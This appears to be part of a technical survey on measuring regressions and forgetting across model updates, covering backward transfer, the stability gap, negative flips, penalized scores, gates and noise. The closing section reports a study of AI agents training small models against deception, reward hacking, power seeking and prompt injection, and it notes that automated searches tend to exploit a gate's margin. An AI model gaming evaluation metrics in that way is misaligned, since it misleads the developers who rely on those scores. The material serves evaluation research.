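$$\langle g,\,g_k\rangle\ge 0\quad\text{for every earlier task }k$$

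When an update breaks this condition for any task, GEM replaces it with the nearest update that meets the condition for every task. A gain on one old task therefore cannot offset a loss on another during training, at least on the stored examples, but it can still do so in the backward transfer score.

In 2018 Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues proposed separating positive transfer from forgetting. Asadi and colleagues use their scheme and give these formulas, with scores on a scale from 0 to 1:

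$$\text{BWT}^{+}=\max(\text{BWT},0)\qquad \text{F}=-\min(\text{BWT},0)\qquad \text{REM}=1-\text{F}$$

$\text{BWT}^{+}$ is positive backward transfer, $\text{F}$ is forgetting and $\text{REM}$ is "remembering". Separating gains from losses makes a table easier to read, but it doesn't reveal hidden losses, because the formulas average over tasks first. In the example with changes of −30, +15 and +15, positive transfer and forgetting are both zero and remembering is a perfect 1.

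Separating gains from losses before averaging does fix the problem. If $\Delta_i$ is the change on old task $i$, and there are $n$ old tasks, then

$$\text{mean gain}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\max(\Delta_i,0)\qquad\qquad \text{mean loss}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\max(-\Delta_i,0)$$

The mean gain and the mean loss are both 10 points in the example, so the loss is visible. But noise raises both numbers, because a chance fall in one task no longer cancels a chance rise in another. If each score has a standard error of 1.9 points, an unchanged model will show a mean gain and a mean loss of about 1.1 points each.

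The order of the two steps affects how to read published results. On the Android data, Asadi and colleagues report backward transfer of +0.148, forgetting of 0 and remembering of 1 for their method, which they call perfect retention. Their formulas give those forgetting and remembering scores whenever gains outweigh losses on average, so some groups of malware families may still have lost accuracy. Their forgetting figures for other methods don't always match the formula. LwF has backward transfer of −0.163 on the same data, so its forgetting should be 0.163, but the table lists 0.090.

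Reporting several measures together avoids some of these problems. *Brain-inspired hierarchical modularity for general continual learning* (Yan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports forgetting, backward transfer, final accuracy and average accuracy over the course of training for models that learn from images and text. The accuracy figures let readers check whether a method shows little forgetting because it didn't learn much to begin with.

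### The stability gap

Researchers usually fill in the accuracy matrix by testing the model only when it finishes a task. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato mentioned that testing more often could measure how fast a model learns. De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2022), in *Continual Evaluation for Lifelong Learning*, tested after every training update and found what they named the *stability gap*, in which accuracy on old tasks collapsed when training on a new task began, then partly recovered before the usual time for testing.

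Their main experiments used experience replay, which mixes a small store of old examples into the new training data. They also found the gap in GEM, in methods that train a model to imitate its earlier outputs, and in methods that penalise changes to important parameters. The gap was larger when successive tasks differed more.

To measure the collapse, they take the lowest accuracy that each old task reached at any time after the model had learned it, and average these minimums. If $A(E_i,f_n)$ is the accuracy on task $i$ after update $n$, and $t_i$ is the update at which training on task $i$ ended, then during task $k$, at update $t$,

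$$\text{min-ACC}=\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{i=1}^{k-1}\;\min_{t_i<n\le t}A(E_i,f_n)$$

*Worst-case accuracy* adds the model's current accuracy on the newest task:

$$\text{WC-ACC}=\frac{1}{k}A(E_k,f_t)+\left(1-\frac{1}{k}\right)\text{min-ACC}$$

At the end of a task, final average accuracy cannot be lower than this, because no old task can finish below its own minimum.

In one experiment, a network learned 100 classes of photographs in 20 tasks. Its final average accuracy was 32.9%, but its average minimum accuracy was 0.5%, so accuracy on the typical old task had fallen almost to zero at some point. Worst-case accuracy was 4.1%, and about 3.6 points of that came from the newest task.

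Both measures still let gains on one task offset losses on another. In the average minimum, a higher minimum on one old task can offset a total collapse on another, which worst-group accuracy would not allow. The average minimum also depends on how often the evaluator tests the model. When De Lange and colleagues tested every 1,000 updates instead of every update, it rose from 0.5% to 3.6%, so figures from different testing schedules are not comparable.

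A temporary collapse matters most when people use a model while it is still learning. De Lange and colleagues point to safety-critical uses and to attackers who could trigger a collapse by controlling the incoming data. A developer who releases only finished versions can ignore a collapse if performance fully recovers, but needs to test again if training stops early.

Part of the collapse may happen in the network's final layer. In *Exploring the Stability Gap in Continual Learning*, Łapacz, Marczak and colleagues (2024) measured the largest fall on an old task as a share of its accuracy before the new task began. With 100 classes of small photographs split into five tasks, the average fall was 54%. They then replaced only the trained network's final classification layer with a simpler rule, which compares the network's internal representation of an image with the average representation of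 each class's stored examples and picks the most similar class. The fall shrank to 24%, and final average accuracy rose from 25.5% to 35.2%. Much of the apparent forgetting was therefore a failure to use information that the network still held.

### Forgetting in language-model post-training

When a language model seems to have forgotten something, the knowledge may also be either gone or just harder to retrieve. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after *post-training*, the training that follows a language model's initial training on a huge body of text. They tested nearly 30 combinations of model and training method on 12 multiple-choice benchmarks covering about 100 subjects.

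"Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale" compares a model's answers question by question instead of averaging over tasks, because remembering one US president does not make up for forgetting another. It defines forgetting as the share of questions that the model answered correctly before post-training and wrongly after it, and backward transfer as the share that went from wrong to right. This differs from other definitions of backward transfer, and it counts only gains.

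The table shows their results, in percentage points, for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B after *instruction tuning*, which trains a model to follow users' requests.

| Category | Forgetting | Backward transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Common sense | 6.9 | 11.2 |
| Culture | 25.3 | 3.9 |
| Logic | 10.9 | 17.0 |
| Knowledge | 20.6 | 10.8 |
| Language | 10.4 | 8.9 |
| Liberal arts | 7.6 | 9.8 |
| Mathematics | 7.3 | 19.3 |
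| Science and technology | 5.9 | 15.1 |
| **Total** | **10.8** | **11.4** |

Overall accuracy rose by only about 0.6 points. But by the study's estimate, the model lost about a fifth of the answers it had previously gotten right other than by chance, and about a third of those in culture.

The category names can mislead. "Culture" contains only two tests, one on sports and one on film recommendations, and "knowledge" includes a test of counting objects. Harmon and colleagues also grouped together tests that showed similar patterns of forgetting and improvement, which makes the categories look more different than they would if the groups had been fixed in advance.

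Guessing complicates the measurement. On questions with two options, a model that guesses every time will switch from right to wrong on a quarter of them if it takes the test twice. The study therefore subtracts the flips it expects from chance. With accuracy $a$ before training, accuracy $a'$ after it, and $k$ options per question, the correction is

$$\text{chance flips}=\frac{(1-a)(1-a')}{k-1}$$

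The correction subtracts the same amount from both forgetting and backward transfer, and neither can go below zero. For the model that always guesses between two options, it subtracts 25 points, which is exactly the right amount.

The correction is too small for models that know some of the answers. Suppose an unchanged model scores 60% on four-option questions and guesses afresh each time it doesn't know the answer. It would switch from right to wrong on 10% of the questions between two attempts, but the formula subtracts only 5.3 points. A lucky guess is more likely than other correct answers to be wrong the next time, because the model has to guess again, and the formula doesn't account for this.

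In practice the excess may be smaller, because models often repeat the same guess. The study includes INTELLECT-2, a large model that Harmon and colleagues suspect hardly differs from the model it started from. Its forgetting of 1.3 points and backward transfer of 1.4 points give a rough idea of the noise for a model of that strength. Llama's 10.8 points are well above that noise.

Results varied a lot with the kind of training. The number before "B" is the model's size in billions of parameters.

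| Training | Model | Forgetting | Backward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further pretraining on code | Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 7.6 | 6.2 |
| Instruction tuning | Qwen2.5 7B | 8.2 | 11.0 |
| Instruction tuning | Qwen2.5 32B | 6.7 | 8.2 |
| Reasoning, from a base model | R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 9.3 | 15.4 |
| Reasoning, small dataset | LIMO 32B | 2.6 | 6.2 |
| Reasoning about code, large dataset | Nemotron 7B | 17.7 | 6.7 |

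Within a family of models, larger ones generally forgot less. Harmon and colleagues note that earlier work on models of 1 to 7 billion parameters found the opposite, and that their own results show much less forgetting than most continual-learning studies. They attribute the difference to the training sequences in those studies, which don't match how developers train language models.

Some of the measured forgetting comes from how models present their answers. The Nemotron code models sometimes gave a number when the question asked for a letter, or put the answer inside Python code. A mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct 7B, sometimes produced random text in several languages, and its measured forgetting was 21.4 points. Harmon and colleagues acknowledge that their measure counts a failure to elicit knowledge as forgetting, even if the model still has that knowledge.

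Whether that is a flaw depends on the use. A company whose software reads a single letter from each reply is harmed equally by both causes, but a researcher who wants to know what the training erased needs to separate them. Harmon and colleagues measured severe forgetting when they gave the code-trained models an ordinary chat prompt, but most of the measured forgetting disappeared when they put a few worked examples in the prompt to show the expected format.

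## Subtracting a penalty for regressions

Separate figures for gains and losses show what a change cost, but they don't settle whether it was worth making. The *regression-penalized gain* settles that with one number, λ, which sets how many points of gain it takes to cancel one point of loss. It combines the mean gain and mean loss from the previous section, taken over all the domains:

$$G_\lambda=\text{mean gain}-\lambda\times\text{mean loss}$$

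In the running example, A gained 75 points in total and lost 30, so over five domains its mean gain is 15 and its mean loss is 6. C has a mean gain of 17.4 and a mean loss of 16. B has a mean gain of 4 and lost nothing. Base always scores zero.

| λ | A (15 − 6λ) | B (4) | C (17.4 − 16λ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 4 | 17.4 |
| 1 | 9 | 4 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | −14.6 |
| 3 | −3 | 4 | −30.6 |

At λ = 1 the score is the average change, so the rule ranks models as the plain average does. C falls below Base once λ passes 1.09, B overtakes A past 1.83, and A falls below Base past 2.5. A model's break-even λ is its mean gain divided by its mean loss, and a developer can report that ratio without choosing a λ.

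### What a finite λ still allows

Any finite λ penalizes a loss without forbidding it. With λ = 2, a model with C's gains would beat Base if it answered more than 46.5% of harmless requests, even though Base answered 90%. Raising λ to 5 moves that threshold to 72.6%. Gains over Base in the other four domains can total at most 140 points, so at λ = 10 they could not make up for a fall of more than 14 points in answering harmless requests. As λ grows without limit, the rule approaches a veto on any loss in any domain.

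The penalty depends only on the total loss across domains. Losing 6 points in each of five domains is penalised as much as losing 30 in one, and a fall from 90 to 60 is penalised as much as a fall from 40 to 10. *Pessimistic Evaluation* (2024) lists such a penalty among rules for search engines that emphasise the worst results, but the penalty gives no extra protection to a domain that was already weak.

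Squaring the losses makes one large loss count for more than several small ones with the same total. *IF-GEO* (2026), a method for making web pages more visible in AI-generated answers to many different queries, averages the squares of the losses and ignores the gains. Under that measure, a 30-point loss in one domain counts five times as much as a 6-point loss in each of five domains.

### Search engines and training against the penalty

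Search-engine researchers were using this rule by 2013. Collins-Thompson, Bennett and colleagues (2014), in *TREC 2013 Web Track Overview*, describe a competition, organised with the US standards agency NIST, in which teams tried to improve on a baseline search system without badly damaging the results for any of 50 queries. Each query acted as a domain. They multiplied losses by α + 1, so their α is λ − 1. Rearranging the score shows what α measures:

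$$G_\lambda=\text{average change}-(\lambda-1)\times\text{mean loss}$$

α is the extra weight on losses, added to the weight of 1 that a plain average already gives them. Benham, Moffat and Culpepper warn in *On The Pluses and Minuses of Risk* that this invites mistakes. An evaluator who sets α = 2 to make losses count double makes them count triple, which would put A below Base in the running example. They recommend stating the whole multiplier, 1 + α.

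NIST's *Web Track results* for an entry from Jiangsu University show how quickly raising λ can turn a positive score negative. On one measure of search quality, the entry beat the baseline by 0.116 on average. Its score was 0.003 with λ = 2 and −0.446 with λ = 6. These figures imply a mean gain of about 0.228 and a mean loss of about 0.112, so the score is zero when λ is about 2.

Tuning a system for the penalized score does not guarantee a good score. The University of Waterloo tuned an entry for λ = 2, but NIST's *Web Track results* show that it scored −0.093 on the type of measure it was tuned for, while submitting the baseline unchanged would have scored zero.

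A developer can also reduce the penalty by making a smaller change. At λ = 3, A scores −3. A model with one tenth of each of A's changes would score −0.3, which looks much safer, but its gains would still be only 2.5 times its losses. *When Lower Harm Misleads* (2026) found this effect in classifiers whose predictions change when somebody corrects a concept they rely on. In one test, a training penalty on harm left 8.5% of the harm but only 9.3% of the useful gain. The penalty had mostly made the classifier respond less to corrections, so its apparent advantage almost disappeared when models were compared at equal levels of harm.

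### Positive and negative flips

The same rule works when every test question is its own domain. A question that goes from wrong to right is a *positive flip*, and one that goes from right to wrong is a *negative flip*. In *Positive-Congruent Training*, Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) defined the *negative flip rate* (NFR) as the share of all test questions that are negative flips. This is what Harmon and colleagues call forgetting, before they correct for guessing.

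The change in accuracy is the positive flip rate minus the NFR, so it doesn't show how large either rate is. Cai, Mansimov and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP*, give the example of an update that fixes 6% of the answers and breaks 5%, raising accuracy by one point. With λ = 2, that update scores −4. An update that fixed 1% and broke nothing would raise accuracy by the same amount but score +1.

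Yan and colleagues found such differences in practice. When they trained the same image classifier twice, the error rates were 30.24% and 30.29%, but on 6.44% of the images the second model was wrong where the first had been right. They then added a training penalty for departing from the old model's outputs, with extra weight on images that the old model had classified correctly. This lowered the NFR to 2.35%, with about the same error rate (30.47%). A new model that copied the old one exactly would have an NFR of zero but would be no more accurate.

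Papers also divide the number of flips by different totals. Cai and colleagues define *negative flip impact* as the NFR divided by the new model's error rate, which gives the share of the new model's errors that the old model did not make. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, divide by the number of questions the old model answered correctly. The table applies all three definitions to Sheng and Lu's counts for two updates on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects.

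| | Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3 | Mistral 0.2 to Mistral 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Change in accuracy, points | +2.1 | +1.8 |
| Negative flips, share of all questions | 12.2% | 7.8% |
| Negative flips, share of new model's errors | 21.6% | 11.0% |
| Negative flips, share of old model's correct answers | 29.3% | 28.3% |

The Qwen update turned far more correct answers into wrong ones, but the two updates look almost equally damaging in the last row because the older Qwen model had more correct answers to begin with. Negative flip impact can also make a bad model look better. An update with an NFR of 3% has an impact of 30% if the new model's error rate is 10%, but only 10% if the error rate is 30%.

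### Flips between language-model versions

In *MUSCLE*, Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned successive versions of open language models for the same tasks and counted the flips. The tasks included HellaSwag, in which a model chooses the most plausible continuation of a passage, and GSM8K, a test of school mathematics.

| Update | Test | Old accuracy | New accuracy | NFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
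| Llama 1 to Llama 2 | HellaSwag | 72.7% | 72.9% | 10.3% |
| Llama 1 to Llama 2 | GSM8K | 24.5% | 33.1% | 8.5% |
| Phi 1.5 to Phi 2 | HellaSwag | 69.8% | 78.0% | 3.1% |
| Phi 1.5 to Phi 2 | GSM8K | 30.0% | 48.2% | 5.9% |

Llama's accuracy on HellaSwag hardly changed after the update, even though one answer in ten went from right to wrong. Echterhoff and colleagues generally found more of these flips where accuracy improved less.

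Sheng and Lu's newer measurements fit that pattern only loosely, and they show that a large gain in accuracy doesn't guarantee few regressions. Across five updates on MMLU-Pro, the change in accuracy ranged from −0.6 to +14.2 points, but every new model got wrong 25% to 29% of the questions the old model had answered correctly. On GSM8K, the Mistral update gained 12.7 points but got wrong 23.6% of the questions its predecessor had answered correctly, while the update from Qwen 2 to Qwen 2.5 gained 9.2 points and got wrong only 4.2%.

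To reduce flips, Echterhoff and colleagues trained a small set of extra parameters. They trained the model towards the old version where it predicted the next piece of text wrongly, and towards the new version elsewhere. For Llama on HellaSwag, the NFR fell from 10.3% to 6.1% and accuracy rose to 79.5%. Higher accuracy alone removes some flips, but flips fell by 41% while errors fell by only 24%. The method worked poorly when the old model was weak. On GSM8K, where Phi 1 had scored 3.4%, it lowered the accuracy of Phi 1.5 by three points and barely reduced flips.

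Protecting old answers can also mean losing new ones. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) notes that one method of protecting an image classifier's old categories may make it learn new ones less well. Sheng and Lu tried sending the 10% of questions that looked riskiest back to the old model. For the Qwen 2 update on GSM8K, one version of this repaired 12 negative flips but lowered accuracy by 0.3 points, so it must have undone about 16 positive flips. This lowers the plain average but raises the penalized score for any λ above about 1.3.

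### The cost of noise

A rule that charges more for losses than it credits for gains also charges for noise. Suppose that nothing has changed, and that the measured change in each domain has a normally distributed error with standard deviation σ. The mean gain and the mean loss will each be about 0.4σ on average, so

$$E[G_\lambda]=(1-\lambda)\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\approx(1-\lambda)\times 0.4\,\sigma$$

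On the earlier tests of 250 fresh prompts per domain, σ for the difference between two scores is about 2.7 points. Noise alone would give an unchanged model an average of −1.1 at λ = 2 and −4.3 at λ = 5. With the same noise in all five domains, B would average about 2.6 instead of 4 at λ = 5, even though it had no real losses.

The penalty for noise is largest when each domain has few prompts. If a developer divided the same 1,250 prompts among 50 domains instead of five, the unchanged model's expected score at λ = 2 would fall from −1.1 to −3.4. A developer can therefore reduce the penalty by merging domains, though a merged domain can hide real losses. Adding domains of the same size wouldn't change the expected score, but it would make the penalty for noise more consistent.

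Comparing individual answers can be noisier still. When *MUSCLE* tested conversation summarising, it counted a summary as a negative flip if its overlap with a reference summary fell by any amount. The Llama update raised the average overlap from 32.1 to 32.3, yet 49% of the summaries counted as worse. *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) found that models often alternate between right and wrong answers to the same question during a single training run, so the flips a developer finds depend partly on when training stopped.

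### Telling real losses from noise

Evaluators can use a *dead zone* to exclude small changes. If they subtract 5 points from every loss and count any negative result as zero, the mean loss from noise in the 250-prompt example falls from 1.1 points to 0.03. They have to do the same to the gains, or an unchanged model will score about +1. However, a model can then lose up to 5 points in every domain without penalty.

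Benham and colleagues tried a smooth alternative, an S-shaped curve that gives little weight to small differences. They fitted it so that the largest possible loss counted about twice as much as the largest possible gain, but for differences of about 0.24 on their scale of 0 to 1, it weights a loss about 4.5 times as heavily as an equal gain. With this curve, two of the eight search systems they compared went from better than the baseline to worse, though none differed significantly from the baseline under either method.

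Testing both models on the same questions removes much of the noise, because questions that are easy or hard for both cancel out. If 2% of answers flip in each direction on a 250-prompt test, σ falls from about 2.7 points to 1.3. *Did You Forget What I Asked?* (2026), a study of whether models still follow an instruction when they also have another task to do, uses McNemar's test for such paired results. With $n_+$ positive flips and $n_-$ negative ones, the statistic is

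$$\chi^2=\frac{(|n_+-n_-|-1)^2}{n_++n_-}$$

In Cai and colleagues' example of 1,000 questions, 60 answers were fixed and 50 were broken. McNemar's statistic, with continuity correction, is 0.74, below the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level, so the gain could easily be due to chance. But the test compares only the two totals, so it cannot show whether the 50 broken answers were real losses.

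*Hypothesis Testing for the Risk-Sensitive Evaluation of Retrieval Systems* adapts the paired t test to the penalized score. Benham and colleagues describe the resulting statistic as the score divided by its standard error, with values beyond ±2 counted as significant. When λ exceeds 1, noise alone pushes the score below zero. At λ = 2, an unchanged model with independent, normally distributed errors would have an average statistic of −2 with about 59 domains. Evaluators can avoid this problem by testing the old model twice and comparing the new model's score with the retest's score.

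Asking each question several times helps distinguish a change between model versions from variation between runs. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) asked each model 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions ten times and checked whether each question's share of correct answers had changed by more than the estimated noise. For the update from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, comparing single answers suggested that 329 questions had switched between right and wrong. The repeated test did not confirm 83 of these, and it found 179 changed questions that the single answers had missed, for a total of 425.

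Some of those 425 are probably noise too. The published threshold for Llama was a change of 0.167, so a difference of two correct answers in ten counted as real. If a model's true chance of answering correctly is one half, two sets of ten answers will differ by at least that much about half the time. The results for the update from Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3 are more convincing because the median change among flagged questions was nine answers in ten. Qwen's overall accuracy rose by 2.8 points, while 15.3% of questions improved and 12.7% got worse. Law was the only one of the four subjects in which more questions got worse than improved.

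### Choosing λ

If evaluators can estimate the harms involved, λ should be the harm done by a new error divided by the harm prevented by fixing an old one. This ratio can be large in security. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues, 2024) reports that an updated image classifier can resist manipulated images better overall but still be fooled by some that its predecessor resisted. Attackers can look for those images, so better average resistance offers little protection.

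Users' habits can also justify a λ above 1. Echterhoff and colleagues, citing 2019 work by Bansal and colleagues on people's mental models of AI systems, argue that an update can upset a user's sense of what the model does well. Suppose users catch 80% of errors on requests where they have learned to distrust the model, but only 20% where they trust it. Fixing an old error then prevents 0.2 uncaught errors on average, while a new error on a trusted request adds 0.8, so λ is 4. λ should fall towards 1 as users learn where the new model fails, and it is already 1 for someone who never used the old model.

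The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman found that people feel a loss of money about twice as strongly as an equal gain, a pattern called loss aversion, so Benham and colleagues suggest λ = 2 as a reference point. They acknowledge that search results may be different and that only user studies could show this. Published papers on search have used values of λ from 2 to 21. In the running example, B beats A by one point at λ = 2 but loses at λ = 1.8, so the developer's choice of model would depend on an analogy with money.

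Some developers can avoid choosing λ by picking the model with the fewest negative flips among those about as accurate as an ordinary update. Schumann, Mansimov and colleagues (2023) did this in *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* by blending the old and new models' parameters. They cut flips by up to two thirds while keeping the improvement in accuracy. The approach doesn't suit A and B because it needs candidates that are almost equally accurate, and their averages are 79 and 74.

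## Pass-or-fail limits on losses

A developer who cannot justify any particular λ can set a limit on losses instead. A *gate* is a pass-or-fail check that rejects a model whatever its total score, and its *margin* is the largest loss it tolerates in a guard domain. From the models that pass, the developer picks the one that improves the target domains most. If $T$ is the set of target domains, $b_i$ and $x_i$ are the old and new scores in domain $i$, and $m_j$ is the margin in guard domain $j$, the rule is

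$$\text{maximise}\quad\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{i\in T}(x_i-b_i)\qquad\text{subject to}\quad x_j\ge b_j-m_j\ \text{ for every guard domain } j$$

Here is the running example with a margin of 5 points in each of the three guard domains.

| Model | Mean gain in target domains | Largest loss in a guard domain | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0 | 0 | Passes |
| A | 37.5 | 30 | Fails |
| B | 7 | 0 | Passes, and wins |
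| C | 43.5 | 80 | Fails |

No gain can make up for a loss beyond the margin, but a loss within the margin carries no penalty. A model that gained 8 points in each target domain and lost 4 in each guard domain would beat B. An automated search therefore tends to use up the margin whenever losing points in a guard domain allows gains elsewhere. The verdict also changes abruptly at the limit. With C's gains, a model would win if it answered 85% of harmless requests but fail if it answered 84%.

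### Two tests for a loss

Measured scores are noisy, so a gate also needs a way to decide whether a loss exceeds the margin. Companies have worked on this problem for *A/B tests*, in which they give a new version of a product to a random group of users and compare them with users of the old version. Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024), in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, describe Spotify's rules for judging the results. *Success metrics* are what a change should improve, and *guardrail metrics* are what it must not damage by more than a margin, so they correspond to target and guard domains. In one example, a change is meant to increase the minutes of music people play, and podcast minutes are the guardrail, in case music grows at the expense of podcasts. They note that drug trials similarly use some outcomes to measure whether a drug works and others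 to measure whether it is safe.

Spotify uses two kinds of test for losses. A *deterioration test* starts from the assumption that nothing got worse and looks for evidence of a loss. A *non-inferiority test* starts from the assumption that the loss is at least as large as the margin, and the new version passes only if the data rule this out. If δ is the true change and $m$ the margin, the starting assumptions are

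$$\text{deterioration: }\ \delta\ge 0\qquad\qquad\text{non-inferiority: }\ \delta\le -m$$

With few questions, almost every model passes a deterioration test but fails a non-inferiority test. Spotify's *Better Product Decisions with Guardrail Metrics* illustrates the weaker evidence from a deterioration test with a confidence interval for sales that extends above zero, which means there is no significant fall. But such an interval can also extend far below zero, in which case a large loss remains possible.

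The table gives the chance of passing each test for a model whose baseline answered 90% of harmless requests. It assumes fresh prompts for each model, a margin of 5 points and a 5% significance level.

| Prompts per model | True change | Passes deterioration test | Passes non-inferiority test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | None | 95% | 21% |
| 50 | −10 points | 59% | 1% |
| 250 | None | 95% | 59% |
| 250 | −10 points | 6% | Under 1% |
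| 5,000 | −3 points | Under 1% | 93% |

With 50 prompts, the deterioration test would usually pass a model that lost twice the margin, but with 5,000 it would almost always reject a model whose loss was well within the margin. So when a developer uses this test as a gate, the number of prompts, rather than the developer, effectively sets the margin.

The *power* of a non-inferiority test is the chance that a model with no real loss passes it. If the baseline's true rate is $p$, a power of 80% requires about

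$$n=\frac{2p(1-p)\,(1.64+0.84)^2}{m^2}$$

prompts per model. For $p=0.9$ and a 5-point margin, that is about 445. Halving the margin quadruples the number, and a 1-point margin needs about 11,000. Testing both models on the same prompts cuts that to about 2,500 if 2% of answers flip in each direction.

### Several guard domains at once

Spotify's rule, as Schultzberg and colleagues summarise it, is to release a change if it is significantly better on at least one success metric and significantly non-inferior on every guardrail metric.

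Extra success metrics give a useless change more chances to look good by luck, so Spotify makes each of those tests stricter as their number grows. Extra guardrails don't require this, because a change that worsens one guardrail metric too much must still pass that metric's test, and it has at most a 5% chance of doing so however many other tests there are.

Extra guardrails make it harder for a good model to pass. A good model will pass all of five independent tests with 80% power each only 33% of the time ($0.8^5=0.33$). To keep the overall chance at 80% or more, a developer can cut each test's chance of wrongly failing a good model from one in five to one in 25. In the example above, that raises the number of prompts per domain from about 445 to about 830.

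B lost nothing in any of the three guard domains, but with 250 fresh prompts per domain, it would pass non-inferiority tests in all three only about a quarter of the time. With 1,000 prompts per domain, it would pass about 94% of the time.

Spotify also runs a deterioration test on every success and guardrail metric. A large experiment can show both that podcast listening fell and that the drop was smaller than the margin, and the team may want to know both. The usual alternative is to combine all the metrics into one, often as a weighted sum. Schultzberg and colleagues object that designing such a metric requires long research and wide agreement within the company, and that experimenters can find a complicated one hard to interpret.

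The 5% limit applies to one change tested once. Suppose an automated search submits 20 methods, each with a true loss equal to the margin. The chance that at least one passes is 64%, and the search will report it if its score is high enough.

### Drift across releases

A gate does not stop small losses from adding up when each release becomes the baseline for the next. Suppose a gate allows the rate of answering harmless requests to drop by up to 5 points, and each release lowers it by 4. Every release passes, but after five releases the rate has fallen from 90% to 70%.

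Spotify warns product teams about a similar problem with metrics that nobody monitors. A single fall of 0.2% looks harmless, but a hundred such falls compound to a loss of about 18%.

The remedy is to compare every release with one fixed reference model. If that model is Base, the second release is already 8 points down and fails. The developer has to keep a working copy of the reference and retest it whenever the questions or the grading change, since its old scores would no longer be comparable.

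A fixed reference does not protect later improvements. If a guard score rises from 90 to 98, the next release could drop to 85 and still pass. Comparing each release with both the fixed reference and the previous release would prevent that drop, though the score could still fall to 85 in smaller steps. The developer can also raise the reference level after a clear improvement. The new level should come from a fresh test of the improved model, not from its best earlier score.

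### Capping the total

A softer alternative to a veto is to cap the overall score when an important rating is very low. *Nemotron-Labs-VisualCreation* (2026), from NVIDIA, does this in the reward for training an image generator. Another model rates how well each image matches the request, with up to six ratings from 0 to 10, and a weighted average turns the ratings into a score between 0 and 1. If any of five ratings is 3 or lower, the score is capped at 0.35 for the wrong subjects or the wrong number of them, 0.50 for badly rendered text, 0.55 for wrong attributes, and 0.65 for wrong layout or poses. The stated purpose is to keep averaging from hiding severe failures.

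An image that is perfect except for its text, which rates 3, would average 0.86 with NVIDIA's weights, but the cap lowers its score to 0.50. If the text had rated 4, the score would have been 0.88. The cap also hides other faults, because while the text rates 3, every other rating could fall from 10 to 5.5 before the score dropped below 0.50.

In the running example, a developer could cap the average at 50 for any model that scores 30 or less in some domain. C's average would fall from 71.4 to 50, below Base's 70, but A's would stay at 79. This kind of cap depends on scores rather than changes in scores, so it does not penalize A's 30-point fall.

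### AI agents working against a gate

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents optimise a score protected by a gate. The agents tried to fix ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open language models, one kind at a time. For each kind, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier results, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor and received a score. The rules barred agents from training on test questions or copying a stronger model's behaviour.

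The score was the geometric mean of headroom closed over three to five benchmarks, and it was zero if any benchmark failed to improve. This is stricter than a geometric mean of raw scores, because even a small loss in a strong domain brings the total to zero. Strong results on some benchmarks can still mask a weak one, though less than in a plain average. The best method against sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs) scored 26% overall after closing 67.7% of the headroom on one benchmark and 33.3% on another, so it must have closed less than 10% on the third. A plain average would have been over 33%.

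The gate tested three general abilities: knowledge (300 questions from MMLU), school mathematics (200 from GSM8K) and following precise instructions (200 prompts from IFEval). It rejected a model if the model's 95% confidence interval on any of the three lay entirely below the untrained model's. Each behaviour also had a benchmark that the agents never saw, to check whether a fix worked beyond the tests they were optimising for.

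| Behaviour to fix | Model | Headroom closed | IFEval fell by 9.5 to 12 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking (exploiting a stand-in for the real goal) | Qwen3.5-2B | 96% | |
| Deception | Gemma-2-2B | 82% | Yes |
| Prompt injection (obeying instructions planted in documents) | Qwen3.5-2B | 79% | Yes |
| Jailbreaks (complying with disguised harmful requests) | Phi-4-mini | 67% | Yes |
| Social bias | Olmo-3-7B | 60% | |
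| Privacy violation | Phi-4-mini | 57% | Yes |
| Power seeking | Llama-3.2-3B | 41% | |
| Hallucination | Llama-3.2-3B | 40% | Yes |
| Concealing uncertainty | Olmo-3-7B | 39% | |
| Sycophancy | Qwen3.5-2B | 26% | |

The top method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten behaviours. Chen and colleagues then used the hidden benchmark to choose one of the leading methods for each behaviour, applied it to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and found that the gains persisted. They also ran Petri, an auditing tool in which one AI invents scenarios to provoke the bad behaviour and a judge rates the result from 1 to 10. The trained models did better than the untrained ones in almost every comparison. Because nobody had selected methods by their Petri ratings, these results are the cleanest evidence that the fixes were real.

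A higher score did not always mean a safer model. Chen and colleagues audited four methods against deception that had passed the gate with positive scores. The lowest-ranked one rated 8.1, worse than the untrained model's 7.5. The middle-ranked method and the winner rated about the same, at 5.4 and 5.7. For prompt injection, the winner rated only slightly better than the middle-ranked method, at 2.1 against 2.5. Four methods for each behaviour are too few to show where the gains stop, but in both cases methods well below the top of the leaderboard already provided most of the benefit.

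### Optimising a single benchmark

Chen and colleagues also tested whether the agents needed several benchmarks. They scored one team on a single prompt-injection benchmark, and its best method closed 70.9% of the headroom there. On two others that the team had not optimised for, the method closed 2.0% and −11.9%, but on the usual hidden benchmark it closed 69.4%. They conclude that optimising for a single benchmark does not reliably produce a general fix. The mixed results support that conclusion more than a claim that such fixes never generalise.

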